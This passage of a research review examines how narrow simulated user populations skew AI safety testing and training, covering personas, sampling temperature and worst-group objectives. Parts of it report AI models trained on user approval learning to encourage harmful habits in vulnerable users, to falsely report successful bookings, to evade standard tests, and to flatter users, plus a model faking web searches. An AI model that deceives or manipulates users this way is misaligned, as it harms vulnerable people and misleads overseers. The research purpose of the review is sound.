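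The closest available comparison is about medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of a medical problem. Most used one of three AI assistants to work out what was wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When given the full description directly, the assistants named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same assistants did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches and their own knowledge.

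Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated patients, who did better than the real ones and whose results varied less. The simulated results only weakly predicted how well real people would do. One possible reason is that real people left important information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulation with too little variety in how patients describe their symptoms could easily produce only the conversation that led to emergency care.

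This is good evidence that simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is in a field where mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about severe harm, because the participants weren't ill, the study measured whether they chose correctly, and the assistants (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can predict how often rare events will occur and check the predictions afterwards, at least when the test starts from real users' words. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved, for instance by producing forbidden content or deceiving the user, and compared this with the rate after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations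 over four releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator, while pretending to have searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the test and the real product. The average error also grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when they used openings from the WildChat conversations of 2023 and 2024.

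The method has no simulated users and measures the model's misbehaviour, so it provides little information about what happens to people afterwards. It also can't reliably find extremely rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among one million. But a developer could check a simulated population the same way, by publishing the rate of some dangerous reply among simulated users and measuring the rate among real users after release.

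Severe outcomes are hard to count even within a simulation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes 180 pairings of simulated patients with AI therapists. One of the therapists was deliberately harmful. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients dropped out or, in the simulation, died by suicide. Suicide and harm to others were so rare that many of the differences between therapists were not statistically significant. The harmful therapist had the fewest recorded self-harm crises, probably because its patients left before reaching that point, so a developer who counted only recorded crises would have ranked it as the safest.

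Companies also test beyond typical users. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Archiwaranguprok (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built simulated users from 18 reported cases of severe harm. A narrow population matters less for these tests because they don't depend on a vulnerable user turning up by chance, but they can still give wrong results if the simulated users behave unrealistically. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of their responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The rate in real use could be higher, because most real conversations are easier than the test, or lower, if real users hint at what simulated users say openly.

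The claim that narrow simulations hide severe harm is an inference, and its weakest step is the assumption that simulated people vary too little in the traits that make real people vulnerable. Researchers have measured the narrowing in survey answers and ordinary conversations, but hardly at all in simulations of people in crisis, where a model might exaggerate distress instead. A test that samples typical users and counts how many come to harm is still more likely to underestimate harm than to overestimate it. The evidence doesn't support any particular correction, such as multiplying the simulated rate by ten.

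## What happens when an assistant is trained on a population that is too narrow?

An assistant trained on simulated users gets no practice with the kinds of people the simulation leaves out. Adding those people can make matters worse if the training rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, a model learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of simulated users who approved of it, while treating nearly everyone else well.

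### The training loop

In this kind of training, the assistant answers a simulated user, the user reacts, and a score for the outcome becomes the reward. The score may be the user's own rating or another model's prediction of how the user will be doing a month later. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work by researchers who consider this approach promising.

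Too little variety in simulated users can harm training even for ordinary tasks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to exploit the quirks of their simulated user, so their training rewards stayed high while they got worse at the actual tasks. The experiment compared a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1, which gives nearly the same reply every time, with one at 1.0. The results point to more varied simulators as the key remedy.

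A rare group has little influence on an average reward. Suppose the calorie target scores 0.1 points higher than general tips for most users, but 5 points lower for one user in 1,000. If the assistant has to give everyone the same advice, switching to the target changes the average reward by

0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 5 = +0.0949

so training favours the target. The harm to the vulnerable users cancels only a twentieth of the gain. To tip the balance, each of them would have to lose 99.9 points, on a scale that has only 10. If the simulation contains none of them, the change is +0.1, whether the target would merely annoy them or put them in hospital.

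Training on real people's preferences dilutes the influence of small groups in the same way. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a single reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and a group's influence grows with its share of the data (*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, 2026). In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that a widely used training algorithm adds to the problem by judging each answer against others generated at the same time, which favours the dominant preferences. They propose comparing each answer instead with past rewards from people with similar preferences.

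The arithmetic changes if the assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart. If p is the vulnerable share, then

average reward = (1 − p) × reward from other users + p × reward from vulnerable users

and the assistant can raise each part separately. The highest-scoring answer for vulnerable users is then the same whether p is 10% or 0.1%. A small p slows the learning, because 10,000 practice conversations include only about ten with the 0.1%, but it doesn't change what there is to learn. When p is 0, the second part disappears, and the assistant treats vulnerable users in whatever way carries over from everybody else.

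### An experiment with users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta assistant that already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

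| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants support for it | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky step | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
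| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the assistant on those, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

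Real populations contain many people who would rather hear a hard truth, so the researchers then divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users wanted the assistant to endorse their habit, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The assistant also saw notes about each user that hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions.

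Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the vast majority of users appropriate advice. A version trained with 10% gameable users was given two different descriptions of the same man, who had quit methamphetamine three days earlier. It urged him to take methamphetamine to get through the working week when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but helped him look for other ways to cope when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

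The model could also target gameable users without such obvious hints. In further tests with an even mix of users, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target gameable users faster than before. In another version, the two groups began with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

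Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of the therapy users were gameable, there was no difference. The tests use material such as quiz questions and unfinished sentences, which give no sign that the user is gameable.

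Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the behaviour in the therapy setting but made the model look better on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming false success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

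The researchers saw similar harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that such behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often. The gameable users were instructed to approve of bad advice, no real people took part, and the models are now more than two years old. The 2% share of gameable users is also much larger than the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week, although the researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the group were smaller. Their method of choosing training examples could have contributed to the effect, since users who react strongly are more likely to give the highest and lowest ratings.

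### Leaving vulnerable users out, or rewarding their approval

A narrow simulated population would hide this kind of targeting from testers. Suppose a tester scores each of the trained assistant's conversations from 1 to 7, giving 1 to those with gameable users and 6 to the rest. If 2% of 1,000 simulated users are gameable, the average is 5.9, and the tester can find the 20 terrible conversations by checking individual scores. If the simulation leaves out the gameable users, every conversation scores 6. The favourite-colour result makes this harder to fix, because the trait that triggers the harm may be one that no tester would think to vary.

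If the developer trains and tests the assistant on the same narrow population, the assistant cannot learn this targeting. The danger is greatest when the developer trains an assistant on the approval of real users and then tests it on simulated ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues recommend checking the model's replies on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

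Widening the training population can also do harm. Suppose the developer of the diet assistant adds simulated users with eating disorders, and one of them asks for a dangerously low calorie target. She would rate the assistant 9 if it agreed and 3 if it refused, but a month later her wellbeing would be 2 if it had agreed and 6 if it had refused. The assistant would have learned neither response without her, but training with her teaches it to agree if the reward is her rating and to refuse if the reward is her later wellbeing.

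*RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences before assigning the reward. This improves the reward, but it will still be wrong if the simulator underestimates severe harm.

### Approval from real users

Real users also tend to approve of some conversations that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions ("disempowerment potential") had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

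In conversations with signs of actual distortion, approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their actions or value judgements had been distorted. This is probably because the signs of distorted actions and judgements often included regret, whereas people who hold a false belief usually don't know it's false. A reward based on approval would therefore penalise some of the harm that users notice and encourage some of the harm that they don't.

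This evidence is limited because people choose whether to leave a rating, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. User approval also doesn't automatically become the reward. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those preferred by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

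OpenAI met the problem more directly in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The model's scores on OpenAI's own tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term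 feedback".

OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the changes may have caused the problem together. The episode shows that average approval can hide a fault even when users have all their natural variety. It doesn't show that simulated users are too narrow, because the trial used real people. A developer who measures average approval in a narrow simulation can miss faults both because of the averaging and because the users lack variety.

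### Training for the worst-off

Instead of maximising the average reward across all users, a developer can give more weight to users who do badly. One option is to maximise the worst-group reward, which is the average reward in the group that does worst. Another is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward among a chosen fraction of users with the lowest rewards.

Suppose 98 of 100 users are ordinary and two are vulnerable. General tips give everyone a score of 6, while the calorie target gives the ordinary users 6.2 and the vulnerable ones 1.

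| What training maximises | General tips | Calorie target | Calorie target, vulnerable users missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all users | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Average of the worst-off group | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Average of the worst-off 5% (CVaR) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The calorie target scores better on the average, and general tips score better on the other two objectives. If the simulation leaves out the two vulnerable users, the target scores better on all three.

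The size of the tail matters too. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* shows that CVaR, the average score of a chosen worst-off fraction, moves exactly with the overall average when cases below the top score are rarer than that fraction. For example, if unharmed users score 1, harmed users score 0, and one user in 1,000 is harmed, the overall average is 0.999 and the average of the worst-off 5% is 0.98. Halving the rate of harm raises these figures to 0.9995 and 0.99. In this case, the 5% measure would rank two versions of the assistant the same way the overall average does.

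In tests on small language models, training on the tail improved performance there. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared models trained on their worst 10% of replies with models trained on their worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scored from 0 to 1. On the worst 20% of replies, the models trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 and the others scored 0.29. On the worst 80%, they scored 0.79 and the others 0.89, but this reversal may be noise, because the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.25. On a safety task and a toxicity task, training on the worst 10% gave better results on both measures.

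Liu and colleagues also built a model that takes the tail size as a setting, so a developer can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. On the film reviews, it scored 0.67 on its worst 20% and 0.90 on its worst 80%.

However, the tail in these tests consists of the model's worst replies to a given prompt. Improving those replies protects users from an unusually bad one, but not a user for whom the usual reply is dangerous. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) has the same limitation. It warns that training on ordinary samples may teach a model very little about low-scoring outputs, so it trains a sampler to find them.

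Worst-group training works less well as the minority group gets smaller. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested it on a film-review task in which the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. The paper compared the standard method, which learns each group's preferences separately, with a new method that also learns from everyone what the groups have in common. The table shows how well the results suited the minority.

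| Minority's share of the data | Standard worst-group training | With shared preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |

Training with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808. The standard method scores lower because it estimates the minority's preferences from the minority's own data, and a small sample gives a poor estimate. In a similar experiment, the minority needed about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. Learning shared preferences helped most when the minority was small, but on a mathematics task it did worse than the standard method when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. Even the 1% share in this experiment is ten times that of the vulnerable dieters in the first example. Learning shared preferences may help those dieters least, because they are endangered by how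 they differ from other users.

These objectives also magnify errors in the simulation. Suppose two personas in 100 score 3 points too low because the simulator exaggerates their distress. The average falls by only 0.06, but if both personas are among the worst-off 5%, CVaR falls by 1.2, and training will put a lot of weight on responding to the exaggerated distress.

If the reward is user approval, training meant to protect the worst-off users can teach the assistant to exploit them. In the therapy experiment, gameable users would have given good advice a low rating. Worst-group training would treat them as the users the assistant was failing, and would push the assistant harder towards telling them what they wanted to hear.

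None of these methods can recover a group that the simulation lacks. Even a narrow simulated population has a worst-off 5%, so a developer who trains on CVaR will always have a tail to improve. If the population has no vulnerable users, that tail consists of ordinary dieters who found the advice slightly disappointing.

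## Can sampling settings or different prompts restore the spread?

The easiest ways to widen a narrow population keep the same personas and change how the model produces its answers. Raising the temperature usually adds little spread. Asking the model to state a whole distribution of answers adds a lot, often too much, and nobody has shown that the shares it gives are accurate for a reaction as rare as 1 in 1,000.

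### What temperature does

A model draws each answer from a set of probabilities, and the temperature T changes them before the draw:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the answers)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and near 0 the model almost always gives the most likely one. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together.

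Suppose the developer of the diet assistant asks a persona to rate, on the scale from 0 to 10, how she is doing a month after receiving her calorie target. The middle column shows the probability the model assigns to each of three possible answers.

| Answer | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (slightly better) | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.854 |
| 3 (worse) | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
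| 1 (severely harmed) | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Average answer | 5.99 | 5.94 | 5.51 |

At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability (0.990, 0.138 and 0.032) and divides it by their sum, 1.159. The rare answer becomes 27 times as common, rising from 0.1% to about 2.7%. This happens for every persona with these probabilities, whether she is recovering from anorexia or has never worried about food. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the simulation overstates severe harm 27-fold.

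The average falls too, because the added answers are all on one side. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) makes the same point about survey answers and reports that lowering the temperature increased the error in the averages. Yet according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), most survey simulations use a temperature of 0.7 as a compromise between variety and repeatability. In the example, that setting reduces the rare answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

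### Higher temperatures usually add little

In Özkan's tests, the SD ratio stayed near 0.5 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* attributes this to missing variance between personas, which a higher temperature doesn't restore because it only makes each individual answer more random. A simulated nurse and a simulated student who should answer differently still have the same most likely answer at any temperature.

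This explains why temperature can't restore the right kind of variety, but it doesn't fully explain the flat ratio. Randomness within each persona's answers also counts towards the total variance, so more varied answers should have raised the ratio. Raising the temperature probably made the answers only slightly more varied.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion questions at a temperature of 1, 50 times for each of 100 pairs of persona and question. It gave the same answer every time in 57 pairs, and one answer more than 90% of the time in 80. They also gave it a much simpler task, which was to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A 200 times out of 200.

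Raising the temperature does little to restore the spread. On some tasks of this kind, the model's internal probabilities made the most likely answer more than a million times as likely as the next. At a temperature of 2, the most OpenAI's interface allows, million-to-one odds only fall to a thousand to one. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17. On 13 opinion questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the share of simulated answers on the wrong option only from 49% to 46%.

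Other studies found similarly small effects:

- In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), three temperatures gave nearly the same averages and only modestly different standard deviations, although individual answers changed more.
- Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 for personas played by Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The variance of the answers rose from 0.068 to 0.078, which is only a 7% increase in standard deviation. The answers were still too narrow, and more of them were invalid.
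- *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) had the opposite problem, with simulated design preferences spread too evenly over the options. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 didn't fix that either.

Models differ, however, in how much their answers vary. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. Changing the temperature should have more effect on a model whose probabilities are less concentrated, so developers have to test the model they are using.

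### When temperature did widen the distribution

Higher temperatures clearly helped in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025). The study reran nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain, using Qwen-32B in place of human participants. At low temperatures, the model's orders clustered on a few numbers, while people's orders varied widely. Higher temperatures spread the model's orders out and generally brought them closer to the human distribution. The best combination of temperature and related settings reduced the distance from the human answers by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment.

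This experiment differed from the survey tests in several ways. Every simulated participant received the same instructions, with no persona, so all the variety came from random draws. The answers were numbers from a wide range. A model may write such a number in several pieces, and temperature affects each piece. The researchers also tested temperatures up to 4, far above what most commercial services allow.

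High temperatures also made the model produce unusable text. At temperatures above 1.5, often far fewer simulations finished with valid answers, even with three attempts at each answer, and the researchers excluded the unfinished ones. The best temperature varied between experiments, and the researchers found it by comparing the results with human answers to the same task. A developer who already had human answers for the calorie target would have less need of the simulation.

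Simulated answers may vary more and still be matched to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not improve predictions of how individuals in the mega-study differed from the average. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) examines how people and a model interpret words such as "only". It argues that repeated runs of one model vary through noise around a single judgement, while people differ because they interpret the words differently.

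### Reordering and rephrasing the question

Changing the question can spread out answers that stay the same when the temperature changes. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which gave 36 versions. Each persona still answered only once, so the method needed no extra model calls. On 100 opinion questions, the share of answers on the wrong option fell from 46% to 36%. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

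Some of the added variety matched real differences. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans became more correlated with the real gaps (rising from 0.57 to 0.68), whereas pure noise would have made them less correlated.

But part of the added spread may come from the layout of the question. When Williams, Weeber and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Phi-3's average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale, much more than people's answers usually do. Mixing the two orders cancels some of this bias, but it also widens the spread of the pooled answers, even if no persona has become more distinctive. The method also can't produce an answer, such as a persona's report that she has stopped eating, if the model wouldn't give it under any of the 36 versions.

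### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. The prompt in the original paper, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

The method rests on the idea that raters' preference for familiar text makes a model favour its most typical response. The paper tests this preference on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. A reply that was fairly typical compared with the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two than a reply that was fairly untypical.

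If the model always gives its most typical response, the developer can ask for several responses at once. A model that repeats the same joke about coffee when asked for one will give five different jokes when asked for five, but the list doesn't show how common each should be. If the prompt also asks for each joke's probability, the answer can come close to the range of jokes the model learned before post-training.

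Models repeatedly asked to name an American state kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities for the states, they closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. This is good evidence that asking for probabilities recovers what the model learned, but the match is with word frequency. The share of dieters who would react badly to a calorie target is a different kind of quantity, and training text may not contain it.

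In creative writing, verbalized sampling reportedly made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompts did. A test closer to user simulation used 200 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Models played the person being persuaded. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real people, and GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a smaller model trained on such conversations. The simulated people still used more complicated language than real ones. More capable models benefited more.

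Asking directly for the distribution also works on opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o what share of Americans would choose each answer. The stated distributions put 22% of answers on the wrong option, compared with 46% for the pooled personas. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, the share was 34%, compared with 49% for the personas.

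### Too much spread, and a correction

Özkan tested verbalized sampling on three models from different developers (GLM-5.2, a Qwen model and a Gemma model). It raised the fidelity score by 7 to 10 points in all three, but the SD ratios rose from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37.

This replaces an underestimate of rare harm with an overestimate, which is 6- to 11-fold in the earlier illustration of harm above a threshold.

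A correction that sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to a power above 1, as a temperature below 1 does, changes the average as well as the spread. Suppose the model's stated distribution has 20% of users scoring 0, 50% scoring 5 and 30% scoring 10, for an average of 5.5. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives about 11%, 66% and 24%, which raises the average to 5.7. A mean-preserving correction moves equal amounts from both ends to the middle, giving 12%, 66% and 22%, so the average stays at 5.5. With more than three answers, many distributions have the same average and a smaller spread, and the mean-preserving correction uses the one closest to the stated distribution.

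In Özkan's tests, plain sharpening lowered fidelity by four points. The mean-preserving correction brought the SD ratio down to 1.11 and raised fidelity by 2.1 points. At that ratio, the illustration would still have about 3,400 harmed people per million, 2.5 times the true number.

Calibrating the correction also requires human answers. Without them, the developer can't measure the SD ratio for a new question and has to assume that the simulated spread overshoots by as much as it did on earlier questions. Because the correction acts on the whole distribution, it shrinks the lower tail whether that tail was too large or already accurate.

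### Assigning the answers to personas

A stated distribution doesn't show the developer which persona gave which answer. Özkan proposes obtaining the distribution first, with one request per scenario, and then assigning each persona an answer based on how common the answer is in the whole population and how well it suits the persona's profile. This avoids the clustering on one option that he found when personas chose independently, and it takes the same number of requests for a thousand personas as for ten.

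The rule for assigning reactions to personas is an assumption about who is harmed. Suppose the model states that 1 user in 1,000 would react severely to the calorie target. With 1,000 personas, the developer has one severe reaction to assign. If 20 personas have a history of eating disorders, and the rule makes each of them 50 times as likely to receive it as any other persona, the chance that it goes to one of the 20 is 1,000 ÷ 1,980, or about 51%. The stated distribution doesn't support the figure of 50. Comparing the pooled answers with human data can't test it either, because the totals are the same whichever persona receives the severe reaction. If the developer later finds in the simulation that users with eating disorders are at higher risk, that result comes from the assumed figure of 50.

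The method also produces outcomes without the behaviour that led to them. A developer needs a user's messages to test whether the assistant notices that she is in danger, and a model still has to write those messages one at a time.

### Stated probabilities for rare reactions

None of these survey comparisons tests whether a stated probability of 1 in 1,000 is accurate. Errors about such a small group barely change the fidelity score. The figure is also hard to check against real people, because a survey of 2,000 would contain only about two such reactions.

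The model may have recalled the number from its training data, as Özkan suspects happened when a model closely matched a well-known election result. A recalled rate could come from a clinical trial that excluded people with eating disorders, or from news stories that focus on the worst cases. For a new product, the training data may contain no rate to recall, but the model will still give a number if asked. Jang and colleagues warn that, without human data, researchers can't verify in advance whether a stated distribution is accurate for a new population.

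The prompts are more useful for listing reactions than for counting them. In Zhang and colleagues' creative writing tests, lowering the maximum probability in the prompt made the responses more varied. A developer could likewise ask for reactions that fewer than 1% of users would have, and might learn of a user who treats the calorie target as a limit to beat. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, 94% against 92%. Either kind of list can improve coverage, but the developer still has to find out elsewhere how many users would react in each way.

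## Do richer or better-grounded personas bring back the missing people?

Personas built from richer data about real people make a simulated population more accurate and more varied, but no kind tested so far has restored the full human range. In the best published result, personas built from surveys and two-hour interviews raised the SD ratio from 0.70 to 0.87. A persona can reproduce a vulnerability only if the data reveal it, and the people most at risk may never have supplied any.

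Persona grounding means building personas from data about real people instead of letting a model invent them. The hope is that a persona that explains more of the variation between people also spreads out the model's best guesses. A persona with habits, beliefs and history should do this better than one that lists only age and sex. The model would then be able to distinguish between Ana and Jan, who are both under 40 but reacted to the calorie target in opposite ways.

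### From census tables to chat logs

The lightest kind of grounding uses population statistics. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, Nvidia's collection of personas. For the American set, a statistical model draws combinations of traits from census tables, so that education, sex and place of residence occur together about as often as they do in the US population. A language model then writes a profile from these traits and a separate personality description. When a language model had to invent the population without the tables, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. But a census doesn't record traits such as fear of gaining weight, so the model still has to make those up.

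Life stories give personas more detail. In *Anamnesis* (2026), a base model invents a person by answering questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study of American life. Another prompt then establishes the narrator's traits, such as age and politics, and the developer picks a set of stories whose mix of traits matches the target population. *Synthia* (2025) stays closer to real people by having a model write life stories from users' posts on Bluesky, a social network.

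Survey records describe one real person each. The mega-study's digital twins, for example, drew on answers about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects.

Interviews let people bring up what a questionnaire would miss. In the best-known interview-based study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and views on society, and followed up on their answers. The model that later simulated each person received the whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words.

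Chat logs record behaviour instead of self-description. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) made 7,275 profiles from the WildChat conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions on how the user writes, most with examples from the user's own messages, such as typing "hmm" when hesitating. Simulators with and without a profile then pursued the goals of 600 real conversations. A judge model compared the results with the originals on five aspects of behaviour, and the profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. The whole gain was in manner, as technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. Even with a profile, writing style matched only 26% of the time.

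### Evidence that more detail helps

In the subtitle of *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for detail, that a more detailed and realistic profile "is all you need". They gave simulated people a personality test and found that more detailed profiles produced personalities that were more stable and easier to tell apart. More detail also brought the changes in average traits with age closer to human data. But neither result shows that the simulated people varied as much as real ones, because caricatures would also be stable and easy to tell apart, and the age comparison covers only averages.

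In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan tested whether including real survey answers in personas helps them answer new questions. He built personas from five of each respondent's values and asked them ten questions about other attitudes. Compared with personas that had only demographic details, fidelity rose by 3.6 points out of 100 with one model and 2.9 with another. The gain is modest, but it can't come from repeating answers already in the persona.

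The most famous result is from Park and colleagues. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), their original interview-based simulations scored about 85% on questions from the US General Social Survey, compared with about 70% for simulations given only demographics. The scores are normalized so that 100% would mean a simulation matched people's answers as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

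Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and also measured the spread. Demographic personas had an SD ratio of 0.70, and personas that combined interviews with survey answers had 0.87. In the earlier illustration of harm above a threshold, that change would raise the simulated count from 9 people per million to about 280, which is still four-fifths below the 1,350 who would be harmed. The combined personas' answers to different questions were also less strongly correlated with each other than the demographic personas' answers, but more strongly than people's.

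The gain did not extend to behaviour in five economic games played for real money, where the richer personas predicted people's choices no better than demographic ones. For the calorie target, what a dieter does matters more than what she thinks about dieting. The size of the gain in spread also depends on the model, because demographic personas were only slightly too narrow with the older GPT-4o.

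### Splitting an answer into signal and noise

Ahn and colleagues ask what a persona would have to capture to predict a particular person. They divide each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

Suppose people rate the calorie target 5 on average. Ana rates it 1, and a month later she rates it 2. Her first rating might break down as 5 − 1 − 2.5 − 0.5. She rates most things about a point lower than other people do, she dislikes the calorie target in particular by another 2.5 points, and the last half point is noise, which raised her second rating by half a point instead. The 1-point and 2.5-point differences are stable signal, because they would reappear whenever someone asked her.

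Researchers can estimate the size of these parts by asking people the same questions twice. Participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey answered some questions again about four weeks later. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in their deviations from the average answers, and noise made up the other 38.8%. Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal, 54.8 came from people's reactions to particular questions and 6.4 from their general tendencies.

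No persona can predict the noise, so 61.2% is the most that any simulation could explain. GPT-4.1-mini, given each participant's other survey answers, explained 5.28%, about a twelfth of that maximum. Most of what it missed was therefore lasting differences between people rather than noise.

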